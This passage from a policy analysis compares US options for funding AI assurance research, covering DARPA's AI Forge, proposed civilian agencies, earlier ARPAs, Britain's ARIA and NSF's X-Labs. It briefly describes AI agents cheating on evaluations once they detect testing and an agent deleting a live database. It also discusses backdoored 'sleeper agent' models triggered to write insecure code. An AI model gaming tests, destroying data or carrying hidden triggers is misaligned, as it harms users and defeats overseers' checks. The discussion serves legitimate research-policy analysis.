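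Much of the set-up cost is for a secure building that would last for decades, so adding it to the first year's running cost and treating the total as an annual budget would greatly overstate the yearly cost. The Federation of American Scientists memo gives $400 million to $600 million as the standard cost of building an Energy Department supercomputing facility. Setting up CAISI+ would cost between a quarter and two-thirds of that.

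Kraprayoon's 5 to 10 percent would come out of existing research budgets, while Mahmood's tens of millions would be dedicated funding from Congress.

Staff numbers help to show what kind of organization each plan describes. The AI Security Office would have fewer than 200 full-time employees. Fist and colleagues repeat the Institute for Progress's recommendation that CAISI have 184, with a budget of at least $84 million. The two would be about the same size, but they would use their people very differently:

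| Organization | Money per employee, per year |
|---|---|
| DARPA, with its 2026 budget and 2016 staff | about $20 million |
| AI Security Office, if it spent $1 billion a year | at least $5 million |
| CAISI+, counting technical staff only | $840,000 to $1 million |
| CAISI with 184 staff | about $460,000 |

The contracting column gives a percentage only for the AI Security Office, but budget per employee gives some indication of how much research each agency would buy from others. An agency with $20 million per employee has to buy nearly all its research, while one with $460,000 spends much of its money on its own staff and their computers. CAISI+ would have more money per employee partly because it would run a secure computing site, and its figure would be lower if it included support staff. The $1 billion for the AI Security Office is illustrative, since the proposal does not divide its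 "multi-billion-dollar" program into years.

Most of the plans that could start without Congress start small. Kraprayoon's fellowship could begin with $5 million, and AI Forge began with awards of at most $1.5 million. CAISI+ would need a law and new appropriations, though its author suggests that Commerce and the White House budget office seek initial money by moving existing funds or requesting supplemental funding. Moving funds would cover little of the cost, because Congress provided at least $55 million for all of NIST's AI research and measurement in 2026, less than the memo's low estimate of $67 million a year to run CAISI+.

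The AI Security Office is the exception, because it would begin with $250 million and without a new law. The Institute for Progress does not identify which existing budgets would supply the money, although this sum needs a named source more than any other in the table.

### How many AI Forge projects would the pilot buy?

If outside teams received 80 percent of the $250 million pilot, they would have $200 million. DARPA told universities in June 2026 to expect AI Forge projects of $750,000 to "$3M or higher".

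- At $3 million each, $200 million would buy 66 projects.
- At $1.5 million each, the first round's cap, it would buy 133.
- At $750,000 each, it would buy 266.

The pilot is much bigger than anything AI Forge has announced, at either price. DARPA expects to make only "several" awards a year. At ten a year, the 66 larger projects would take more than six years. Each university can submit only one idea per round, so 266 projects would take more than two rounds even if all 129 participating institutions won each time.

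The comparison is rough. The 80 percent is a target for the office's whole program, while the awards that Miyazono lists for the pilot total $185 million, or 74 percent. That total also includes $45 million for computing clusters. AI Forge excludes cloud computing from its project budgets, so a fairer comparison would divide only the remaining $140 million, which would fund between 46 and 186 projects.

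The programs also differ in the work they fund. The pilot would pay teams partly to attack companies' systems and survey known defenses, while AI Forge pays for fundamental research at universities. A professional team trying to break into an AI company and dozens of university projects looking for a new way to explain a model are not substitutes for each other. The calculation shows how many ideas researchers could try with the same money, but not which program would make AI systems safer.

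### One threat, a field, or research beside other duties

The AI Security Office would start with one threat, tampering that makes a model misbehave in response to a trigger. The AI Forge proposal, Kraprayoon and Mahmood all call for funding a whole field of research. CAISI+ would combine research with testing and emergency advice.

If the Army discovered that a model it uses writes insecure code whenever a prompt mentions a certain base, the AI Security Office could assign the model to its teams that look for this kind of fault. The director of CAISI+ could warn the president the same day, while the center's evaluators checked other models for the same trigger. AI Forge would have nobody of its own to send, but its managers could add the problem to the next six-monthly list. A university might then produce a better detection method a year or more later, which would be too late for this model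 but useful for many others.

Focusing on a single threat makes it clear what the money is for, but another threat may turn out to be more important. If Miyazono is right that stopping sleeper agents means securing every stage of development, the office would have to fund work across the whole field to succeed at its narrow task. Its list of later goals already suggests this broader role.

A field-wide program can cover the sleeper-agent threat without making anyone responsible for it. In AI Forge's June list of challenges, DARPA put poisoned training data under "robustness". It put another challenge under "control", which is to create a verifiable record of every component in an AI system, including code and data that other AI systems wrote. Researchers might sign each component cryptographically and compare a model's behavior before and after an update. DARPA was thinking largely of accidental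 faults, but the same record could expose tampering. Two teams might each solve part of the sleeper-agent problem under different headings, and someone would have to notice that their solutions could be combined.

The existing center at Commerce would also have a claim to the work, because NIST already assigns it to look for backdoors and other covert behavior in adversaries' systems. Miyazono is mainly concerned with American models, but a trigger works the same way in both, so the center and the office would need each other's methods.

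Testing and research overlap in a similar way. DARPA wants tests that predict how an agent will perform in real use, because agents can cheat on ordinary tests once they learn they are being tested. NIST's center has also published work on cheating in agent evaluations. This overlap is the best argument for CAISI+'s combined mandate, since the people who run tests are usually the first to see them fail. The argument is weaker for research not immediately connected to a test, such as the basic science of how models learn.

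Some proposals would give the body powers beyond research. The proposed National AI Laboratory would help with export controls, and ControlAI's institute would regulate. In both cases, a company that gave access to its model could face restrictions because of what the research found. Kraprayoon's consortium would avoid this problem, but it would have no power over a company that ignored its results.

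### Safety, security, reliability and assurance

The title of Hammond's 2023 proposal included "safety". He was writing for a White House that had recently invited AI company leaders to meet Vice President Kamala Harris, and the government opened its AI Safety Institute later that year. By June 2025 a new administration had removed "safety" from the institute's name, and most proposals published from then on don't have the word in their titles.

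The Federation of American Scientists' memos show the change most clearly, because fellows in an AI safety program wrote them. The CAISI+ memo has "Reliability and Security" in its title, but its first recommendation is for the center to "Lead National AI Safety". The interpretability memo describes interpretability as a subfield of AI safety, but has "U.S. Technological Leadership" in its title. Its author argues that unreliable systems would slow the adoption of AI and so put the Trump administration's goals at risk.

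The word "reliability" suits this argument because customers want reliable products whether or not they worry about catastrophe. Kraprayoon cites polling in which only 32 percent of Americans said they trusted AI, and presents better assurance as a way to get more people to use it. The Institute for Progress called for "R&D moonshots to solve AI reliability and security" in its 2025 response to the White House's request for ideas. Mahmood goes further, promising more productive companies and more lethal soldiers. All three propose funding research that safety advocates could support, but they present it as help for an administration that wants AI adopted faster.

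The word "security" implies an enemy, so it suits a defense-led office. The Institute for Progress calls the present a "Sputnik moment" for AI security and compares protection against sleeper agents to air superiority. DARPA's papers for AI Forge often refer to missions and operators. They also use the word "assurance", which suits a military audience because military buyers have long asked for evidence that equipment will work on a mission.

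A proposed body's host only partly explains the use of "security". The word also appears in proposals to house a body in the Commerce Department and in ControlAI's proposal for an independent regulator. A proposal's date and the administration in power explain the wording better. Britain also switched to "security" in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

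The research has changed less than the labels. AI Forge's sandboxing challenge applies "zero trust", a security principle under which nothing inside a system is trusted by default, because, DARPA says, an agent's learned goals may diverge from what its operator intended. This is the alignment problem, which safety researchers were studying long before the Pentagon took it up. Another challenge uses the researchers' term "goal misgeneralization", which means that a model learned the wrong goal in training but the error appears only in a new situation.

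Whether a spending bill funds AI "security", "reliability" or "assurance" could affect who gets a grant. When Replit's agent deleted a live database in 2025, no attacker was involved, so a program restricted to security might exclude the case. A reliability program would cover it but might exclude the theft of model weights. "Assurance" could cover both, although in Americans for Responsible Innovation's regulatory plan it means inspections. Congress would need to define whichever word it used.

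On December 4, 2026, President Trump said that "super intelligence" was a much more accurate term than "artificial intelligence", Giella reports. Federal agencies now use the term for ordinary AI, while ControlAI uses "superintelligent" for systems that it considers a threat to national security. If a law used ControlAI's term but was read with the government's definition, the new regulator could end up overseeing ordinary AI such as spam filters.

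## Building on DARPA or creating a new agency

Congress would have to decide whether DARPA or a new civilian agency should run the research. DARPA already has the staff, legal powers and money, while a new agency could focus entirely on AI assurance. The choice depends on how soon the research could start, how open the results would be, who would be willing to do the work, how much access researchers would get to the strongest models, and whether the program would survive a change of government.

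### The case for DARPA

Using DARPA would not require a law creating a new agency. DARPA already has experienced program managers and can sign flexible research agreements, which a new agency could do only if Congress gave it the same power. An assurance program of $100 million a year would take about 2 percent of DARPA's 2026 budget.

DARPA can also work with classified information. It can tell cleared researchers how intelligence agencies expect an enemy to attack a military AI system, then let them test their defenses on that system. A civilian agency would first need cleared staff and a secure building.

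DARPA has already succeeded with assurance for ordinary software. In its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems program (HACMS), which began in 2012, teams wrote software with a mathematical proof that it met its specification. Some of the software, including the core of an operating system, withstood long attacks by red teams on real vehicles, among them a helicopter. Ammann cites HACMS in *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research program, as evidence that the approach can work.

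HACMS engineers could write down exactly what each piece of software should do, but nobody knows how to write such a specification for a language model that answers any question a user types. DARPA's experience is still valuable, but it doesn't mean the agency is close to solving this harder problem.

### The case for a civilian agency

A civilian agency could start from the needs of hospitals, power companies and courts. It could fund research on why a model that reads X-rays fails on rare diseases, even if the model had no military use. It could also study whether anyone should use a risky kind of AI. DARPA treated that question as settled in AI Forge's challenge on continual learning.

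The director of a new agency would work only on AI assurance. DARPA's director has hundreds of other programs to oversee, and a new one might prefer robotics or biology. A civilian agency could also publish its results by default, open its main office near the AI companies, and recruit people who would not work for the military.

Supporters of a new agency also want a budget that does not compete with weapons research. This advantage is smaller than it appears, because every agency competes with other programs for funding. A new agency in the Commerce Department would share a spending bill with NSF, NASA and the FBI. ARPA-E, the Energy Department's counterpart to DARPA, shares its bill with the country's nuclear weapons program.

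### Three earlier ARPAs

Since 2007 Congress has authorized civilian ARPAs for energy (ARPA-E), health (ARPA-H) and infrastructure (ARPA-I). Their early histories differ mainly because of how and when Congress funded them.

| Agency | Authorized | First funded | First budget | Budget for 2026 | First research projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARPA-E | August 2007 | February 2009 | $400 million | About $350 million | October 2009 |
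| ARPA-H | March 2022 | March 2022 | $1 billion | $1.5 billion | August 2023 |
| ARPA-I | November 2021 | December 2022 | About $3 million | Unclear | June 2025 |

ARPA-E had no funding for eighteen months after President George W. Bush signed the law that authorized it. Bush did not ask Congress for money to start the agency, and its first $400 million came from the stimulus law that Congress passed during the 2009 recession. Within eight months of getting the money, ARPA-E had chosen 37 projects from about 3,700 short proposals in its first competition.

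Congress avoided that wait with ARPA-H by authorizing and funding it in the same law. But officials still had to decide how closely to tie it to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), whose cautious grant reviews it was supposed to avoid. ARPA-H became part of NIH, but its director reports to the health secretary, and Congress barred it from being located on NIH's campus. ARPA-H announced its first award seventeen months after it received its funding.

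ARPA-I had the worst start because Congress gave it a broad mission and almost no money. From September 2023 to June 2024, it consulted transportation experts in four regions. The resulting report, published by the Federation of American Scientists, still left the agency's research priorities to be settled "once fully resourced". Consultation may have been a good use of a small budget in a slow-changing field like infrastructure, but AI models change so quickly that a list of research problems from 2023 would have been badly out of date by 2025.

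All three agencies are part of cabinet departments, which limits their independence. ARPA-E's director reports to the energy secretary. The agency has a separate appropriation, which stops other energy offices from spending its money but does not stop a president from changing its purpose. The 2027 budget request would shift ARPA-E from cutting emissions to AI, fusion fuels and critical minerals, according to ASME's *President’s FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of Energy*. The administration dismissed ARPA-H's first director, Renee Wegrzyn, in February 2025. If one president founded an AI assurance agency to prevent catastrophes, the next could similarly redirect it toward speeding up AI adoption.

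ARPA-E has nevertheless survived repeated attempts to close or shrink it. President Trump proposed abolishing it in every budget of his first term, but Congress raised its funding from $306 million in 2017 to $427 million in 2021. In 2017 the Energy Department held back $91 million because it expected the agency to close. The Government Accountability Office found that this broke the law, and the department released the money.

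The second Trump administration has done more damage. It asked for a 57 percent cut for 2026 (Energy Communities Alliance, *What Does the Reconciliation Bill Mean for the Department of Energy?*). A House subcommittee proposed $350 million, $110 million less than in 2025 (Hill Heat, *Markup of FY26 Energy and Water Development and Related Agencies Bill*, 2025), and the final sum was about the same. For 2027 the president wants to cut another $150 million. A House bill would provide $300 million, 14 percent less than in 2026 (*Appropriations Update* newsletter).

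A founding law and a separate budget line therefore helped protect ARPA-E from closure, but not from cuts. It lost about a quarter of its funding in one year. It also had time to gain supporters in universities and companies across the country before the hardest fights began. A new AI agency would have few such supporters in its first years.

### What evaluators found at ARPA-E

ARPA-E is the best-studied civilian ARPA. The law that created it required an outside review, which a committee of the National Academies completed in 2017. The committee used interviews, ten case studies and the agency's internal records. About half of the projects had led to journal papers, 13 percent had led to patents, and roughly a quarter had attracted further funding. The committee found no sign that ARPA-E was failing, but thought it was too early to expect the agency to have transformed the energy system.

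Anna Goldstein and Venkatesh Narayanamurti provided a comparison for those percentages in 2018, using nearly 4,000 awards that the Energy Department had made since 2009. An ARPA-E award had at least five times the odds of producing both a scientific paper and a patent as a similar award from another part of the department. For example, if one in twenty ordinary awards produced both, about one in five ARPA-E awards would. ARPA-E's researchers produced these inventions without publishing less than others did.

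In 2020 Goldstein and three colleagues followed 25 start-ups that ARPA-E had funded in 2010 and compared them with applicants the agency had rejected, start-ups funded by another government program, and similar clean-energy companies. The ARPA-E companies patented about twice as much as other clean-energy start-ups. They did better in business than the rejected applicants, but not measurably better than clean-energy start-ups in general.

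None of these studies assigned money at random. ARPA-E's managers try to pick the best applicants, who might have produced more patents anyway, and 25 companies are a small sample. Still, the studies agree fairly well, and they suggest that the ARPA model can increase invention in a civilian department but does less to get inventions adopted.

This comparison gives limited support to the case for a civilian agency. The Energy Department's other offices did not use the ARPA model, so the comparison shows the value of a model that DARPA already has. The weak business results are also a concern for AI assurance, which likewise depends on companies adopting what researchers invent. Patents would be a poor measure of an assurance program because the most useful methods may be those that researchers give away.

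### Britain's ARIA and its AI safety program

Britain has created a new, largely independent agency that funds AI safety among other subjects, which no American proposal quite recommends. Parliament passed the law creating the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) in February 2022, and the agency's accounts begin in January 2023. ARIA received £800 million over five years, according to TNW's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024). Under the law, ARIA is to tolerate failure, and ministers cannot dissolve it for ten years.

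Even with secure funding, ARIA took time to become a large funder. In the year to March 2025, its second full year, it spent £30.7 million, of which only £16.5 million went to research. The next year it spent £152.3 million, 84 percent of it on research, according to ARIA's *Annual Report + Accounts 2025–26* (2026). By then it had 86 staff, 15 programs and more than 200 research teams. It was allowed to spend £183.9 million, but it does not aim to spend its full limit because its managers are supposed to stop projects that disappoint.

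Its AI safety program, Safeguarded AI, has tested that principle. When ARIA launched it in April 2024 with £59 million (about $80 million), the main goal was to build a "gatekeeper" that would let other AI systems act only within proven limits. For example, if an AI system proposed a new way to balance an electricity grid, the gatekeeper would block the plan unless it could prove, using a mathematical model of the grid, that the chance of a blackout was below an agreed figure.

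ARIA has since given up much of that plan. In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, it canceled the selection of a team to train specialized AI models for the program. The program's director, David Dalrymple, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models were improving so fast that they would soon have many of the needed abilities. He thought he would probably reject every applicant. A colleague suggested stopping the selection immediately, and the chief executive agreed in a single call.

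The agency then dropped a second planned round, for uses such as energy grids and supply chains, but let existing projects finish. Dalrymple became an adviser after almost three years, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the program from the start, took over in the spring of 2026. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) presents the handover as an example of its fixed terms, which normally last three years and can be extended by two.

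Under the new plan, published in May 2026, the program is building open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents write software and prove it correct. The £18 million meant for the canceled team now pays for these tools. Ammann also concluded that governments were unlikely to agree in time on requiring a gatekeeper, so the program will try to make society harder to attack instead. The first use is cybersecurity, and one candidate is a provably correct firewall for the internet connections that power stations and air traffic control rely on.

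The total budget is still £59 million, and the program is due to end in late 2027. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a 2026 call for two kinds of team, one to build and verify security-critical components and the other to attack them. ARIA's later page *Funded projects* shows that the agency still accepts applications for the first kind. Several of the early mathematical projects have closed.

Safeguarded AI is a good example of the ARPA model's advantages. A manager changed his mind, and ARIA moved £18 million before signing contracts that would have been hard to undo. Some of the burden fell on applicants who had nearly finished their proposals. A grant agency that had promised a competition would probably have held it and awarded the money anyway.

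ARIA's program is a less encouraging example of a lasting commitment to AI assurance. ARIA kept the program's name and budget but shifted its focus somewhat from AI control toward conventional security. The program's gatekeeper was supposed to keep powerful AI systems within proven limits. Verified software would make it harder for an AI agent to break into a power station, but would not explain what the agent is doing or stop it from trying. A new American agency with the same freedom could make a similar shift.

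Much of Britain's direct funding for alignment research comes through the Alignment Project, a grant program run by the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British counterpart of CAISI. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports £27 million in total funding and a first round in which more than 800 applicants competed for 60 grants. The projects include tests of whether economists' work on incentives can help control AI systems. AISI's example supports the case for an enlarged CAISI because it shows that a government testing center can also fund outside research, though the Alignment Project awards grants and is not an ARPA program.

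### X-Labs, a new program inside an old agency

The government could use NSF to change how it funds research without founding an agency or relying on the military. In 2026 NSF launched X-Labs, a $1.5 billion initiative run by a directorate it had set up in 2022 to turn research into products. X-Labs would fund whole teams, which could organize themselves as the work requires, whereas an ordinary NSF grant funds a project that a professor runs alongside teaching.

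Adam Russell, who runs X-Labs, has worked at DARPA, IARPA and ARPA-H, and helped set up the Commerce Department's AI testing center. He told Ruiz (2026), in *A New Model for Science Funding*, that X-Labs aims to "bet on teams rather than bet on projects". Each chosen team starts with a trial phase of about nine months, when it must make some technical progress and work out what kind of organization it should be.

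NSF's X-Labs could suit the parts of AI assurance that DARPA handles badly. A permanent team could maintain a library of models with known hidden flaws and add harder ones whenever a new kind of model appeared. An AI Forge project would end after a year, whereas an X-Lab's trial phase alone lasts nine months. NSF is also a civilian agency, and it didn't need a new law to create X-Labs.

However, X-Labs is for science in general, and its $1.5 billion over a planned ten years comes to $150 million a year for all fields combined. If each laboratory cost $30 million a year, the program could support five. An AI laboratory would have to compete with proposals in physics and biology. Congress could add money for an assurance laboratory, or NSF could reserve a place for one, but neither has done so.

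NSF's own finances are the larger risk. X-Labs would take less than 2 percent of the foundation's 2026 budget but almost 4 percent of the $4.0 billion the president requested for 2027. The House would give NSF $7 billion, according to *APPROPRIATIONS UPDATE*, which is still a 20 percent cut. Professors who lost their grants could reasonably ask why X-Labs kept its money. The program is also too new to have any research results, so for now it shows only that an old agency can create such a program.

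### Talent and the dispute over military money

DARPA can work only with researchers who are willing to take its money. In early 2026, AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, invited researchers to apply to AICRAFT, a small exploratory project funded by DARPA. The company would choose six researchers with untested ideas about alignment, control or interpretability. Its engineers would spend two weeks testing each idea, while the researcher contributed about two hours a week and received $1,000. The best project might get another three months.

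One opponent of the project argued that armed forces are most likely to misuse AI and to deliberately build dangerous AI. The opponent said that making a military system do what its operators want may make it more harmful, so alignment research should also give AI firm values such as respect for peace and the law. The opponent added that recent American military action in Iran and Venezuela made the invitation especially hard to accept.

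Defenders replied that AICRAFT was basic research, which the Pentagon budgets separately from applied work, and so was the same kind of science NSF funds. They also argued that the military will deploy AI whether or not alignment researchers help, but with worse safeguards if they don't. The military also has a strong reason to pay for reliability, they said, because it cannot use a system that pursues hidden goals.

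The first reply is true but does not answer the objection, because "basic" describes how far research is from a product, not who will use it. AE Studio itself recruited applicants by pointing to the military's need for reliable AI. Researchers could reasonably decide that published results will help hospitals as much as armies, but they would have to base that on the likely uses of the research rather than its budget category.

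The second reply is stronger, but it assumes that the research would not change how much the military uses AI. Commanders who trust a system will give it more to do, and Mahmood wants assurance research partly so that soldiers will adopt AI agents sooner. Better methods could make each use safer but lead to many more uses. People who think American military power does more good than harm will accept that trade-off, but the critic would not, even if the research worked perfectly.

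An exchange between a few people is weak evidence of how many researchers would refuse. Other evidence is mixed. About 4,000 Google employees signed a letter in 2018 against Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage, and the company let the contract lapse. But Google researchers later worked on GARD, a defensive program with open results, and nearly 130 universities answered DARPA's request about AI Forge, although a university's interest does not commit its professors.

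Nationality requirements probably exclude more people than moral objections do. AI Forge project leaders must be US citizens or permanent residents. The Alignment Project, by contrast, drew applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and about 15 percent of the research money ARIA awarded in 2025–26 went to recipients outside Britain. A civilian American agency could be equally open if Congress allowed it, although lawmakers worried about China might impose DARPA's restrictions or stricter ones.

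A new agency would have trouble hiring experienced managers, though DARPA is not the only place to find them. Kathleen Fisher, who created HACMS and later ran DARPA's Information Innovation Office, became ARIA's chief executive in February 2026. Russell took a similar path to X-Labs. People who know how to run an ARPA will evidently move to a new organization for an attractive job, but each one hired from DARPA leaves a vacancy there.

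### Speed

DARPA's advantage in speed over a new agency comes almost entirely from not having to wait for Congress. The National Academies recommended an energy ARPA in 2005, and its first awards came four years later. The president's AI Action Plan of July 2025 let DARPA avoid that delay.

DARPA was not especially quick to carry out its instructions in the Action Plan. It launched AI Forge ten months after the plan and, as of early December 2026, more than sixteen months after the plan, does not appear to have announced a winner. ARPA-E made its first awards eight months after receiving its first money, even though it had to build an agency at the same time. The comparison is somewhat favorable to ARPA-E, because Congress wanted the stimulus money spent fast and the Action Plan came with no money. But a new agency with a large first budget can clearly move as fast as an established one.

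ARPA-I's slow start shows that the size of a new agency's first budget matters as much as its timing. If Congress authorized an AI agency but gave it only a few million dollars to start, DARPA would be far ahead by the time the new agency funded any research.

### Openness

Civilian agencies have not consistently been more open than military ones. DARPA encourages the open release of AI Forge's results, and GARD's tools are public. ARIA has a similar policy for Safeguarded AI's tools. But CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, was reportedly ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models.

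Openness about research results is also different from openness about the agency. ARIA publishes more about its AI safety program than DARPA does about AI Forge, even though Parliament exempted ARIA from Britain's freedom of information law and DARPA is subject to the American one, with exceptions for secrets. ARIA has published its program's total budget, the teams, the canceled rounds and the reasons for canceling them. DARPA has not published a total budget for AI Forge.

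Congress could require much of this from either kind of agency, as Senator Schatz's unsuccessful amendment would have done for DARPA. DARPA would still have more reason than a civilian agency to later classify a discovery, such as a flaw that also affects an enemy's AI systems.

### Access to frontier models

No agency on either side of the Atlantic appears to have obtained regular access for outside teams to the internals of the strongest closed models, which is what interpretability researchers most need. AI Forge offers computing and model credits. Google DeepMind gives ARIA's researchers unpaid help in using its AI tools, but using the tools does not let them examine the company's models.

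Good relations with the AI companies may make access easier. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services all support the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, and OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. CAISI has testing agreements with the five leading American laboratories. Both of these civilian testing bodies seem to have closer ties to the companies than DARPA or ARIA does. A new agency would have to negotiate its own agreements or use CAISI's. DARPA can also use CAISI's agreements, because CAISI already takes part in AI Forge.

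Close ties to AI companies can create conflicts of interest. In 2026, ARIA's founding chair, Matt Clifford, took a job managing international affairs at Anthropic and at first planned to keep both positions. The chair of the House of Commons science committee called this a "clear conflict of interest". Clifford announced his resignation from ARIA in September but stayed until November so that the government could look for a successor (Jones, 2026, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*). An agency devoted entirely to AI would need rules on outside jobs from the start. It would face this problem more often than one that also funds biology and climate research, because nearly everyone qualified to lead it could work for the companies it studies.

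### Political durability

DARPA's funding is safer than that of NSF or ARPA-E. For 2027, the president has requested 17 percent more for DARPA and large cuts to the other two, which gives military research a clear financial advantage over civilian research. But DARPA can end AI Forge without a vote in Congress, and few people outside the universities involved might notice.

Closing a new agency would take a public fight, which is largely why ARPA-E still exists. But the agency would have to survive its first few years without results or allies, and its director and purpose could change with each administration. ARIA's ten-year protection would be hard to copy in the United States because one Congress cannot bind the next.

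Congress could also make the research harder to cancel by giving AI assurance its own line in DARPA's annual appropriation. DARPA would then need the appropriations committees' consent to move much of the money elsewhere.
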